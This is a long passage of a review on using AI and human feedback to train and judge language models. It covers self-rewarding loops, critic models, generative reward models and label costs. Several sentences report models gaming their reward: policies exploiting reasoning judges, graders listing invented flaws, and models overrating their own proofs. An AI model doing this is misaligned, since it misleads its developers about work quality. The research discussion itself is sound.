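*From Given to Gathered Evidence* (2026) uses direct scoring to train a model to reason about medical records. The language model Kimi K2.6 scores each written argument from 0 to 1 on four criteria. Because this judge could give a high score to a fluent argument for a wrong answer, the model being trained receives a bonus for a highly rated argument only if its answer is also correct.

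### Models that judge their own answers

The model being trained can also be the judge. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) built a training loop that used Meta's Llama 2 70B in both roles. They first fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to judge. A model wrote the example judgments, but the researchers kept only those that ranked the answers as human raters had.

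Each round then works as follows:

1. A fixed model writes new prompts.
2. The model in training writes four answers to each.
3. It scores every answer three times on a five-point scale, and the researchers average the scores.
4. The best and worst answers form a pair for direct preference optimization, unless their scores are equal.

The next model repeats the process with its own answers and its own scores. The first round produced 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942.

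Each model clearly beat its predecessor when GPT-4 compared their answers. The second model won 55.5% of comparisons with the first, lost 11.7%, and tied the rest. The models also became better judges, although neither round trained them to judge. Their agreement with human rankings rose from 78.7% to 80.4% and then 81.7%. The 1,630 examples had already raised it from 65.1% to 78.7%, so a small amount of human ranking data improved judging more than both rounds of self-training combined.

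The average answer more than doubled in length over the same rounds, which may explain some of the wins. The model improved little at mathematics and logical reasoning. Yuan and colleagues concluded that the method mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has, and they expected the gains to level off. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) addresses the weakness in mathematics by having the model judge individual steps of a solution.

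Newer versions often use a program or a known answer, rather than the model, to check correctness. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a software agent compares two of its own attempts at a programming task that have both passed all the tests, and picks the one with better debugging and editing. The researchers compared the agent's choices with those of Kimi K2.5 throughout training. Agreement was mostly between 0.6 and 0.7, where 1 is perfect, and declined somewhat later on, but the agent kept improving at its tasks.

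### UltraFeedback

A self-rewarding model judges only its own answers. For *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) wanted a public dataset with as much variety as possible that developers without a budget for raters could use. They gathered 63,967 instructions and 17 models, from the small Alpaca 7B to GPT-4. For each instruction, they picked four of the models at random to answer it, which gave 255,864 answers.

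GPT-4 was the only judge. It saw all four answers to an instruction together and scored each from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, with a written reason. The guidelines described what each score meant. Ranking the answers by their average score gives up to six pairs per instruction. The dataset has about 340,000 pairs and a separate critique of every answer.

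The pool included several sizes of the same model family so that answers in a similar style would vary in quality. If all the good answers came from one family, a reward model could learn to recognise that family's style instead of quality.

A reward model trained only on GPT-4's scores predicted human choices correctly 66.8% of the time on average across four public datasets. Accuracy rose to 71.0% when Cui and colleagues added human comparisons to the training data. Some of that gain is unsurprising, because most of the added comparisons came from the same datasets as the tests.

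### Tournaments

Ranking several answers or models from pairwise comparisons requires a single score for each. The simplest way to get one is a round robin, which compares every answer with every other. *AudioRSI* (2026), which trains a model to reason about sound, has the model compare its own answers to a question this way, with 1 point for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. An answer's reward is its average points per comparison. With four answers, each is compared three times, so two wins and a tie give 2.5 / 3 ≈ 0.83.

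The judge in *PrivacyAlign* (2026) also records the size of each win, scoring each pair from −2 to 2. An answer's reward is its average margin over the others, so a narrow win counts for less than a clear one. The number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of answers. Eight answers make 28 pairs, or 56 comparisons if the judge sees each pair in both orders.

A ranking of whole models usually has gaps, because not every model has met every other. Elo ratings fill them with the Bradley-Terry formula on a different scale:

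P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B) / 400))

A 100-point lead means a 64% chance of winning. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, the formula predicts that A will beat C 76% of the time, even if the two have never been compared. After each comparison, points move from the loser to the winner, and an upset moves more points than an expected win. The ratings can also be fitted all at once, as a reward model's scores are.

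The prediction about A and C holds only if strength is a single quantity. Suppose A beats B with better explanations, B beats C with better code, and C beats A with a better tone. If each wins by the same margin, all three get the same rating despite these differences. Ratings therefore depend on the mix of prompts. Bai and colleagues computed separate Elo scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, which showed a trade-off between the two in their human-feedback models.

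Crowd workers made the comparisons behind Bai and colleagues' ratings, but a judge model can also compare answers. In AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 compares each model's answers to 805 prompts with GPT-4 Turbo's. Because every model is compared with GPT-4 Turbo, their win rates alone are enough to rank them. The win rate of Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding model rose from 9.9% to 20.4% on this test.

### Human and AI labels in current models

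*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually complete account of how a current model gets its preference labels. Olmo 3 is a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, which released the training data and code as well as the models. None of the preference signals the report lists comes from human raters.

Many of the labels are assigned without any judge. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, the researchers gave each of 200,000 prompts to a large model, Qwen3 32B, and a tiny one, Qwen3 0.6B, and labelled the large model's answer as the better one without checking individual pairs. The method, called delta learning, assumes that a consistent gap in quality between two answers matters more than how good either of them is. Training Olmo 3 to imitate Qwen3 32B's answers had made it worse, but it improved when trained to prefer those answers to much weaker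 ones.

The version for ordinary chat, with about 260,000 prompts, adds pairs from a GPT judge in the style of UltraFeedback. At first, a newer judge and better answer-writing models gave worse results than the old dataset. The researchers suspected that nearly all the answers were now good, so the two in a pair differed too little in quality. They then always included weak models in the pool and used the worst answer as the rejected one. Both the judge and the size rule favoured long answers, so in conversational data they kept only pairs whose lengths differed by at most 100 tokens.

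Other tests of the size rule give mixed results. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) compared ways of choosing pairs and found that a Qwen-based version of the rule improved the policy's average benchmark score by 0.137 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.037 for UltraFeedback's original pairs. More than half of the gain came from AlpacaEval 2, which a language model judges. The same pairs were much worse for training a reward model, with a gain of 0.100 compared with 0.295. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026), pairs from the two Qwen3 models that Olmo 3 used improved a 1.5-billion-parameter model by only 0.17 points out of 100, while an older mix of preference data improved it by 3.18. The rule may need a larger policy or more varied pairs.

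In Olmo 3's reinforcement learning stage, programs check mathematics, code and precise instructions. Qwen3 32B scores the chat answers from 0 to 1, sometimes with a reference answer. Chat made up about 20% of the prompts for the reasoning version and 29% for the chat version. Ettinger and colleagues dropped the drift penalty and reported that training remained stable.

People still influenced the result. Many of the prompts came from users of public chatbots, and the researchers read sample answers in what they call "vibe tests" before choosing between versions. Human labels may also have influenced it indirectly through the Qwen and GPT models, which other companies trained.

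Olmo 3's mix of human and AI labels doesn't show what mix Anthropic, Google or OpenAI uses. Anthropic used both kinds for Claude 2, and OpenAI still used contractors in 2026, but neither fact establishes the ratio.

Some specialised projects in 2026 used human judgments to guide a judge model. For each training prompt, *PrivacyAlign* had two to six people judge a pair of sample answers and note any sensitive information the answers leaked. One version of its judge reads these notes when it scores new answers to the same prompt. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026), which covers AI answers to search queries, annotators score each answer for factual grounding, safety and format, then rank the answers side by side, so that the judge models will match expert preferences. The annotators work from retrieved notes and the policy's own analysis of what the user wanted.

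## How do models critique answers, and how do critiques become scores?

A preference comparison records which answer is better but not why. A critique names a particular error, which a reader can often check without redoing the whole task. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI, 2022) used addition as one of its test tasks. In its example, the answer to 505,579 + 900,050 is given as 1,505,629, and the critique is that the sixth digit from the right should be 4. To check this, a reader adds one column (5 + 9 = 14) and confirms that nothing carries into it, whereas finding the mistake without the critique would mean redoing the sum.

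Developers can show a model's critiques to a rater, who still judges the answer. They can also use a generative reward model, which writes a critique and turns it into a score without a rater.

### Critiques that help a rater

Saunders and colleagues fine-tuned language models on human-written critiques. The main task was to summarise one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. One summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that it should have mentioned the setting was a video game. Raters who saw the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than raters without them. They also found 50% more of the flaws that people had planted in misleading summaries.

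Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, even though their own answers were harder to fault. But a model could sometimes classify an answer as flawed without being able to describe the flaw, which leaves the rater with nothing specific to check. The gap between detecting flaws and describing them showed no clear sign of closing as models grew.

CriticGPT applied the idea to code written by ChatGPT. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI describe it in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). They trained it with much the same RLHF pipeline as ChatGPT, except that raters compared critiques instead of answers. Rating critiques is difficult for someone who hasn't found the bug, because they can't tell whether a critique missed it. The researchers therefore had contractors plant the bugs:

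1. A contractor edited a model-written answer to add a subtle bug and described the bug as if they had caught it in code review.
2. The contractor checked that an existing critic model missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.
3. The same contractor ranked several critiques of the altered code, knowing what was wrong with it.

Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse. The researchers suspect this was because raters agreed less about critiques when they had no known bug to compare them with.

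Raters preferred the model's critiques to human-written ones in 63% of cases when the code contained ChatGPT's own errors, and in over 80% when the bugs had been planted. The human critics reported a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. McAleese and colleagues attribute the human critics' weaker results mainly to shorter reviews, and then to gaps in their knowledge of particular programming libraries.

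CriticGPT invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did, though less often than ChatGPT. A long list of complaints is more likely to include the real bug and also more likely to include an imaginary one. To control this trade-off, the researchers generated 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + bonus × number of passages commented on

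A larger bonus produces longer critiques. The researchers did not know which setting would be best for raters.

In another test, contractors started from CriticGPT's critique and edited it. They often kept or deleted its comments and less often added their own. The edited critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT's and more thorough than those by people working alone. They contained fewer invented problems than CriticGPT's critiques, but more than those by people working alone. The contractors apparently helped mainly by removing false claims, which is easier than finding bugs.

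CriticGPT also found problems outside programming, in ChatGPT training data that a rater had called "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second reviewer who saw the critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second reviewers without critiques gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. This comparison slightly favors CriticGPT, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged. About three quarters of its flags did not lead to a substantially lower rating.

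The experiments did not test whether raters with a critic produce labels that train a better policy. McAleese and colleagues assumed that catching more bugs would help but warned that a critic could introduce systematic errors.

### When should a person do the rating?

By 2025, a model could be more accurate than the raters it was meant to help. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested what people could still add. The task was to decide whether each sentence in a test set of 1,918 from Google's Gemini was factually accurate. The AI rater searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times. Its confidence was the share of valid runs that agreed with the most common verdict. The human raters came from a Prolific pool screened for general competence but not for skill at fact-checking.

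| Who rated the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| Majority vote of several people | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with people rating the sentences it was unsure about | 89.3% |
| The same, with people also seeing the AI's evidence | 91.3% |

People rated only the 280 sentences, 15% of the total, for which the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. On these, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. Using the human majority for these sentences raises overall accuracy by 0.15 × 10.8, or about 1.6 percentage points, over the AI alone. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off after seeing the results, but a range of other cut-offs also gave higher accuracy than the AI alone.

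They then tried nine kinds of assistance on the hard sentences. Only one significantly improved individual raters' accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. It showed search results and quotations from web pages but left out the AI's reasoning and verdict. Raters who also saw the reasoning and verdict reached about 85% when the AI was right, compared with 71.3% without help, but did significantly worse than unassisted raters when it was wrong. With evidence alone, raters improved to 79.3% when the AI was right and did no worse when it was wrong.

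In a later round, after the pool of raters had practised, individual accuracy without assistance rose from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set. Evidence no longer helped, and seeing the AI's full output, including its confidence, made raters less accurate. Practice may also explain part of the earlier rise from 89.3% to 91.3%, because the raters who saw evidence could have taken part in previous rounds. Generalist raters can evidently get better at fact-checking with practice, so a developer that measures its raters only once may later choose the wrong assistance for them.

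### From critique to score

A generative reward model does the whole rating task itself. DeepSeek-GRM, which Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, is a 27-billion-parameter example from the Chinese company DeepSeek. For each prompt and its answers, the model:

1. writes principles, or criteria for judging answers to this particular prompt;
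2. writes a critique of the answers based on those principles;
3. gives each answer a score from 1 to 10.

The researchers repeat this up to 32 times, shuffling the answers each time, and add up the scores. If answer A gets 7, 8 and 6 in three passes and answer B gets 7, 6 and 7, the first pass is a tie, but A wins 21 to 20 on the total.

Writing the principles first makes the model decide what matters for the prompt. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) gives the example of a programming question, where the code's logic should count for more than its comments. Different passes produce different principles, so adding up their scores reduces random error. An ordinary reward model gives the same answer the same score every time, so repeated runs don't reduce its error.

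Some passes contain poor principles or critiques, so the researchers trained a second reward model, the meta reward model, to predict whether a pass had reached the right verdict. They counted only the 16 of 32 passes that it scored highest.

| Judge | Average of four benchmark scores | Score on answers with a checkable result |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge model, 27B | 67.8 | 58.8 |
| Ordinary reward model, 27B | 68.6 | 66.7 |
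| DeepSeek-GRM, one pass | 69.9 | 59.8 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 passes | 71.0 | 60.4 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, best 16 of 32 passes | 72.8 | 63.2 |
| GPT-4o | 71.3 | 57.6 |

All the 27B judges started from the same model, Gemma 2. Filtering the passes improved the average more than increasing their number from one to 32 did. The ordinary reward model was still better at recognising correct answers to checkable problems, so written reasoning isn't always an advantage.

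Having a model write its own principles doesn't necessarily improve its verdicts. On a set of difficult chat comparisons, GPT-4o scored 76.1% without principles and 75.9% with its own. It scored 77.8% when the researchers kept only principles that led to the right verdict, but that filter requires knowing the right verdicts in advance. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train DeepSeek-GRM to write useful principles, with a reward of 1 if it gave the best answer the highest score and −1 if it didn't. When they removed the principles, its one-pass average fell from 69.9 to 67.5.

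These tests measure how well models judge answers, but a better judge does not always train a better policy. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that judges that reason before their verdict train better policies than judges that don't, though policies can also learn to exploit the reasoning judges.

Some developers now use the model being trained as the judge. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, first used a mix of public and in-house preference data to train its model Kimi K2 to judge answers. During reinforcement learning, K2 writes several answers to a prompt and then compares them in pairs. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes three sets of rubrics for these comparisons. One covers the assistant's basic values, another is meant to prevent the model from gaming the reward, and staff write the third for particular kinds of instructions.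 The resulting ranking is the reward for tasks such as creative writing, where no program can check the answer.

For its V4 models, DeepSeek stopped using ordinary reward models on tasks that are hard to check and trained the policy to judge as well as to answer. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the human contribution as "a minimal set of diverse human annotations", but its description of the method gives no number.

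### Keeping critiques accurate when nobody reads them

Training a critic only on its verdicts leaves the critique unchecked. Bad reasoning seldom leads to the right answer on a hard maths problem, but a critic choosing between two answers is right half the time even if it guesses. Reinforcement learning then rewards whatever critique came before the lucky guess. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) found that verdict-only training made reward models' reasons less consistent with people's. Adding a reward for matching human reasons raised consistency from 25% to 37%, which is still low.

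Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, ran into this problem when they trained a model to grade mathematical proofs. Mathematicians had given each proof 0, 0.5 or 1, and the grader's reward was

1 − |grader's score − expert's score|

A grader that gave 0.5 to a proof worth 0.5 earned the full reward even if the flaws it listed did not exist. The researchers had experts rate the grader's written analyses too, and used these ratings to train a second model, a meta-verifier, to check whether the flaws were real and justified the score. They then multiplied the grader's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so a correct score with invented flaws now earned 0.

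The average rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed equally accurate. This increase is weaker evidence than it looks, because the meta-verifier gave both the reward and the rating. Better evidence comes from experts, who gave a model trained with the system's help 118 out of 120 points for its proofs on the 2024 Putnam, a university mathematics competition.

The meta-verifier also reduced the need for experts. The system graded each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked every reported flaw. If it confirmed enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof got that score. If it confirmed no flaws, the proof got 1. The researchers discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. This procedure still relied on the experts' earlier grades, but it replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training, and spot checks showed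 that its labels agreed well with expert judgments.

Shao and colleagues also found that when a model had to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate grader easily found flaws. They corrected this by basing 24% of the model's reward on the accuracy of its self-assessment, which the separate grader checked.

Proofs have definite errors, whereas the quality of an essay or a piece of advice is harder to pin down. The strongest recent result on such tasks is from October 2026. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, used 60,000 preference comparisons, of which only 12,000 came with a human critique. They trained a meta-critic on these critiques to list the key points that a good critique of a given pair should cover. It then marks each point as correctly covered (m), missing (u) or wrong (e), and combines the counts:

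q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

If a critique covers three points correctly, misses one and gets one wrong, q = 6 / (6 + 1 + 2) ≈ 0.67. An error lowers q more than an omission does, which discourages padding a critique with doubtful claims. The reward is 0 for a wrong verdict and 1 plus a multiple of q for a right one, so a plausible critique that leads to the wrong choice gets no reward.

Sometimes every critique in a batch reaches the wrong verdict, so the model has no better example to learn from. The researchers then show the model which key points one of its critiques missed or got wrong, without revealing the right verdict, and let it try again. The meta-critic is needed only during training.

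Across seven benchmarks, a 12-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 70.3%, compared with 67.4% for verdict-only training on the same pairs. GPT-5.5 judged whether the critiques were reliable by comparing them with human ones. Even with the full method, 17.1% of correct verdicts had unreliable critiques, and this share rose to 25.8% when the researchers removed q from the reward.

Training with the better critic also produced better policies. A small Qwen model's score on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult user requests, rose from 15.2 to 19.2 with the verdict-only critic and to 21.4 with the new one. On a test of precise instructions, its score fell from 84.8 to 83.7 with the verdict-only critic but rose to 87.1 with the new one.

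Li and colleagues held the number of preference labels constant and varied the number of human critiques from none to 12,000. Results improved with each increase. For some pairs, then, a rater's critique is worth buying even when the developer already has the rater's choice. Writing a critique is harder than picking an answer because the rater has to identify the points that decide the comparison.

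### What carries over from checkable tasks

Programs can easily check answers in mathematics and code, so developers would like to train a critic on those tasks and then use it to judge essays. During Kimi K2's training, its developers keep updating the critic on tasks with verifiable rewards. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* credits these updates with improving the critic's judgment on subjective tasks, but its description of the method includes no experiment that isolates the effect.

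Critiquing skill carries over between checkable tasks, though not dependably. In *Critique-Coder* (2025), a model that learned to critique code scored 6.1 points higher than its starting model on logic puzzles, while ordinary reinforcement learning on code helped much less. In *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026), critics trained on question answering advised software agents on other work. One critic raised an agent's success rate on retail customer-service tasks from 50.3% to 58.1%, but there were only 40 tasks, and Kimi K3 did better on them when prompted to act as a critic, without any such training. A critic trained in a different setting lowered success on a set of research questions from 48.8% to 44.5%.

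All of these tasks have a definite right answer or outcome. CriticGPT's success with "flawless" answers is some evidence that critiquing skill transfers more broadly, since most of its training was on code and most of those answers weren't code. However, people had ranked its critiques during training, so it had learned from more than automated checks.

*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) separated the effect of a policy's training prompts from that of its reward. Training on chat prompts with a reward model improved a policy's mathematics nearly as much as training on mathematics with a program that checked the answers. Progress on open-ended tasks continued only with a reward model, and levelled off with a checking program whatever the prompts. The experiment did not train critics, but it suggests that a model won't learn what makes advice or an essay good from checkable tasks alone. A developer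 still needs judgments of open-ended answers from people or another model.

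## Does AI feedback train models as well as human feedback does?

In the two best-known direct comparisons, both from 2023, AI feedback did about as well as human feedback on summaries and simple dialogue, and somewhat worse on general instructions. In a direct comparison, people and a judge model label the same pairs of answers, researchers train one policy on each set of labels, and people then decide which policy answers better. Most later work mixes the two kinds of label. It suggests that a few human labels can still add a lot if they go to the pairs a judge model gets wrong and the raters can check the answers.

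### The same pairs, labelled twice

Lee and colleagues tested three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. The human labels came from datasets that OpenAI published in 2020 and Anthropic published in 2022. The largest PaLM 2 model supplied the AI labels, and the policies were much smaller PaLM 2 models. For the evaluation, three people judged each of about 2,000 sets of answers.

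*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) used short instructions of the kind people type into a chatbot. Sixteen Mechanical Turk workers, chosen because they agreed with the researchers on a test, compared answers to 10,000 instructions. GPT-4 was the judge model, and the policy was a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. For 805 other instructions, people then compared each policy's answers with those from OpenAI's Davinci003.

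| What people decided | Trained on human labels | Trained on AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: preferred to the starting model's | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful dialogue: preferred to the starting model's | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless dialogue: answers rated harmless | 76% | 88% |
| General instructions: preferred to Davinci003's | 55% | 50% |

The differences in the first two rows are not statistically significant. When people ranked the two policies' answers side by side, they preferred the AI-trained policy 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful dialogue. Both kinds of training made summaries longer, and adjusting for length lowered the first row to 61% and 59% but left the gap unchanged. The AI labels were clearly better on harmlessness.

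Lee and colleagues' reward models, unlike their policies, did consistently better when trained on human labels. The reward model trained on human labels matched held-out human labels for summaries 79.3% of the time, compared with 74.2% for the one trained on AI labels. The gap was 8 points for helpful dialogue and 2 for harmless dialogue. One likely reason is that the test labels came from the same source as the human training labels, so a reward model scored higher for learning those raters' habits, including bad ones. This accuracy is therefore a poor guide to the quality of the resulting policy.

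In the AlpacaFarm experiment, the starting model won 44% of its comparisons, so GPT-4's labels produced about half the improvement that human labels did. Each win rate has a standard error of nearly 2 points, so the 5-point gap is suggestive but not conclusive. The human labels also had an advantage, because workers from the same small pool supplied the training labels and graded the results. A policy trained on their choices could learn their tastes. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the people who graded the policies had not supplied the labels.

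Both results are old, although Liu and colleagues still cite Lee's in their 2026 survey on how close AI feedback can get to human feedback. Judge models are much better now. Even within the PaLM 2 family, agreement with human labels on summaries rose from 62.7% for the smallest model to 78.0% for the largest. But policies have improved too, so AI judges and human raters now have to choose between better answers.

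### A better judge or a better teacher?

Some of the improvement credited to AI feedback is due to the choice of model that wrote the example answers. Many open-source projects fine-tuned a policy on answers from GPT-3.5 and then used GPT-4 to judge the policy's outputs, so the policy learned first from a weaker model and then from a stronger one. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) instead had GPT-4 write the example answers and skipped the feedback.

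When GPT-3.5 wrote the examples, AI feedback often raised the win rate by more than 10 percentage points. Imitating GPT-4's answers did as well or better for every base model tested. When GPT-4 both wrote the examples and judged the pairs, the feedback added little or nothing. The results were similar when Claude did both.

Sharma and colleagues illustrate a possible reason with a simulation in which a model chooses among 100 answers of different quality. The teacher's answers are around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. Feedback on the student's own answers can only favour the best answers it already produces, so the student improves more by imitating the teacher. If the student sometimes produced answers above the 80th percentile, feedback could make it better than the teacher.

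This explanation fits Olmo 3, which got worse when it imitated a larger model's answers but improved when it learned to prefer those answers to much weaker ones. A model that is already strong may have no better model to imitate.

Developers ask people to compare answers rather than write them because comparing is easier. But a model may need more computation to compare two answers than to write one, since it has to read both.

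The study included no policy trained on human labels, so it casts doubt on how much AI feedback helps but doesn't show how it compares with human feedback. The study warns against extending the result to RLHF.

### Errors that a vote removes

Whether a crowd of raters can beat a judge model depends on what kind of errors each makes. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that five raters each pick the better answer 70% of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. The majority is right when at least three of them are:

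10 · 0.7³ · 0.3² + 5 · 0.7⁴ · 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.17 = 0.84

Three such raters would reach 78% and seven would reach 87%. Suppose a judge model is right on 80% of pairs and always fails on the same 20%. It would be more accurate than three raters but less accurate than five, and asking it again would not raise its accuracy.

The crowd loses this advantage if its members make the same mistakes. Suppose a fifth of the pairs contain a persuasive wrong answer, and each rater is right on 20% of those pairs and 82.5% of the rest. Each rater is still right 70% of the time overall. The majority of five is now right on 6% of the misleading pairs and 96% of the others. That makes it right 78% of the time overall, slightly worse than the judge.

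Real crowds seem to fall between these two cases. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, a majority vote raised accuracy from 75.1% to 80.6%. Three raters whose mistakes were independent would have reached 84%.

Only some of a real AI judge's errors are random, so voting removes only part of its total error. When Lee and colleagues had PaLM 2 reason about each pair 16 times and averaged the results, agreement with human labels fell from 78.0% to 76.2%. The samples needed some randomness to differ from one another, and agreement dropped as low as 72.8% with more randomness. DeepSeek-GRM, however, benefited a little from repetition.

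Dubois and colleagues measured both random and systematic error. For random error, they counted how often one label differed from the majority of three others from the same source, which was about 35% of the time for crowd workers and 10% for a GPT-4 judge. For systematic error, they compared the majority of four labels from a judge with the majority of four from crowd workers. Even one of the best GPT-4 judges differed in about a third of cases. The crowd's systematic error is zero by definition on this measure, so if most workers made the same mistake and GPT-4 did not, the difference would count as GPT-4's error.

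A reward model also averages out random errors, because it fits its scores to many similar pairs. If a quarter of the labels flip at random, an answer that 80% of raters prefer still wins 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 65% of the labels. With enough data, the reward model will learn to score that answer higher. This is one reason a developer can often buy a single label per pair and spend the rest of the money on more pairs.

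Random labeling errors still hurt training when data is limited. Dubois and colleagues also trained a policy on labels from 13 simulated raters, flipping a quarter of them at random to imitate human inconsistency. That policy won 43% of its comparisons, no better than the starting model, while the policy trained with a single consistent GPT-4 judge won 50%. Some of the simulated raters used weaker models than GPT-4, so the flips may not explain the whole difference.

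Collecting more AI labels does not correct a systematic error in them. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, a 2026 paper, defines bias as any difference between the probability that the AI judge prefers an answer and the probability that people do. If people prefer answer A 60% of the time and the judge prefers it 75% of the time, a million AI labels will give an estimate very close to 75%. The developer needs some human labels to detect the 15-point error. The framework therefore combines a large set of AI labels with a smaller set of human ones.

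### What a label costs

Published prices for a single comparison vary by a factor of nearly a hundred, mostly because the tasks differ.

| Source of the label | Year | Cost | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People comparing video clips (Christiano and colleagues) | 2017 | $0.007 | US minimum wage, a few seconds per comparison |
| People comparing chatbot answers (Dubois and colleagues) | 2023 | $0.30 | Mechanical Turk, median pay of $21 an hour |
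| People comparing summaries (Lee and colleagues) | 2023 | $0.67 | Google Cloud's price per word, 304 words to read |
| Models comparing chatbot answers (Dubois and colleagues) | 2023 | $0.012 | A mix of GPT-4 and cheaper OpenAI models |
| Model comparing summaries (Lee and colleagues) | 2023 | $0.06 | GPT-4's price, written reasoning, both orders |

Dubois and colleagues estimated in AlpacaFarm that AI labels were 25 times cheaper than human ones, and Lee and colleagues estimated that they were more than ten times cheaper. AlpacaFarm's headline figure is 50 times, but that applies to the deliberately noisy labels, half of which were generated randomly at no cost.

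Lee and colleagues left out the cost of training raters and of setting up the judge. Discarding inattentive workers' labels also raises the cost of human feedback. In the 2026 study of pronouns, it more than doubled the cost of the usable labels. The AI prices are all out of date.

At Dubois and colleagues' rates, the invented crowd of five would cost $150 to label 100 pairs five times each, compared with $1.20 for the judge. The crowd would get about four more pairs right, so each extra correct label would cost roughly $40, or nearly $90 at Lee and colleagues' rates. A developer might reasonably refuse to pay that if the judge's errors were scattered across unrelated topics. But the crowd might be worth the money if the errors all favoured confident wrong answers, because the policy would learn to write such answers.

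Asking people only about doubtful pairs is usually cheaper. Suppose the judge is right half the time on one fifth of the pairs and 87.5% of the time on the rest, for an average of 80%. If five raters label only the doubtful fifth and are right on 84% of it, overall accuracy is 0.2 × 0.84 + 0.8 × 0.875 ≈ 87%, which is higher than that of either the judge or the full crowd. This costs about $31 per 100 pairs. Raters tend to do worse on hard pairs, but the arrangement still improves on the judge alone if they are right more than half the time on those pairs.

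### Choosing which pairs people label

Training on human and AI labels together may work no better than training on human labels alone. When Lee and colleagues trained a summarisation policy on both, people preferred its summaries to the starting model's 71% of the time, compared with 74% for a policy trained only on human labels. The difference was not statistically significant.

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, direct the human labels to the pairs that a judge has probably got wrong:

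1. GPT-4o labels every pair.
2. The researchers train a reward model on these labels. For each pair, they subtract the rejected answer's score from the preferred answer's.
3. A large positive difference means that the label fits the general pattern, so they keep it. A large negative one means that the label contradicts the pattern, so they reverse it without asking anyone. People label pairs from the doubtful region in between, starting next to the reversed ones.
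4. The researchers train a new reward model on the labels they trust, counting each human label four times, and repeat the process.

GPT-4o alone labelled the HH-RLHF conversations with 74.7% accuracy. After people had labelled 6% of the pairs, the reward model reached 89.6%. On Reddit summaries, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 88.0% after people had labelled 7% of the pairs. The same number of human labels made little difference when the pairs were chosen at random. In a separate test, five rounds of the procedure without human labels hardly improved accuracy.

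These figures overstate how well the method works, because the researchers collected no new labels for the study. Their "human" labels were the datasets' existing ones, which they had already checked with a reward model to find any that looked wrong. They reversed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in the summary data, then treated the result as the truth. Labels adjusted using one reward model are easier for another to learn, so the 89.6% figure does not measure agreement with real raters.

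The researchers then trained policies on each set of labels and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare the answers with the starting model's.

| Labels used for training | Win rate, conversations | Win rate, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| Original human labels | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| Human labels after the reversals | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| GPT-4o's, corrected with targeted human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |

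The first two rows amount to another direct comparison of human and AI labels, with a newer AI judge than those used in 2023. The gaps are small, similar to those Lee and colleagues found. Correcting the labels produced bigger gains, whether humans or AI had made them.

A developer can also save money by skipping pairs of answers whose winner is predictable. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, score each pair by p(1 − p), where p is the estimated chance that the first answer wins. An even contest scores 0.25, while a 90–10 contest scores only 0.09. In a simulation that ranked 100 items, this method needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, and random pairs did better only with more than 17,500.

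The simulated raters always had an underlying preference, however slight. Real raters may have no preference when two answers are close, and then the comparisons this method selects are the least reliable.

### What a careful human label adds

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared human and AI checking more directly than most researchers have. They collected 40 million preference pairs, mostly from public datasets, and kept 26 million to train reward models. In the first stage, people verified a small portion of the pairs, and judge models labelled the others using prompts that included similar human-labelled pairs. They also selected extra pairs of the kinds the current reward model got wrong. In the second stage, models checked the remaining millions of pairs without new human labels.

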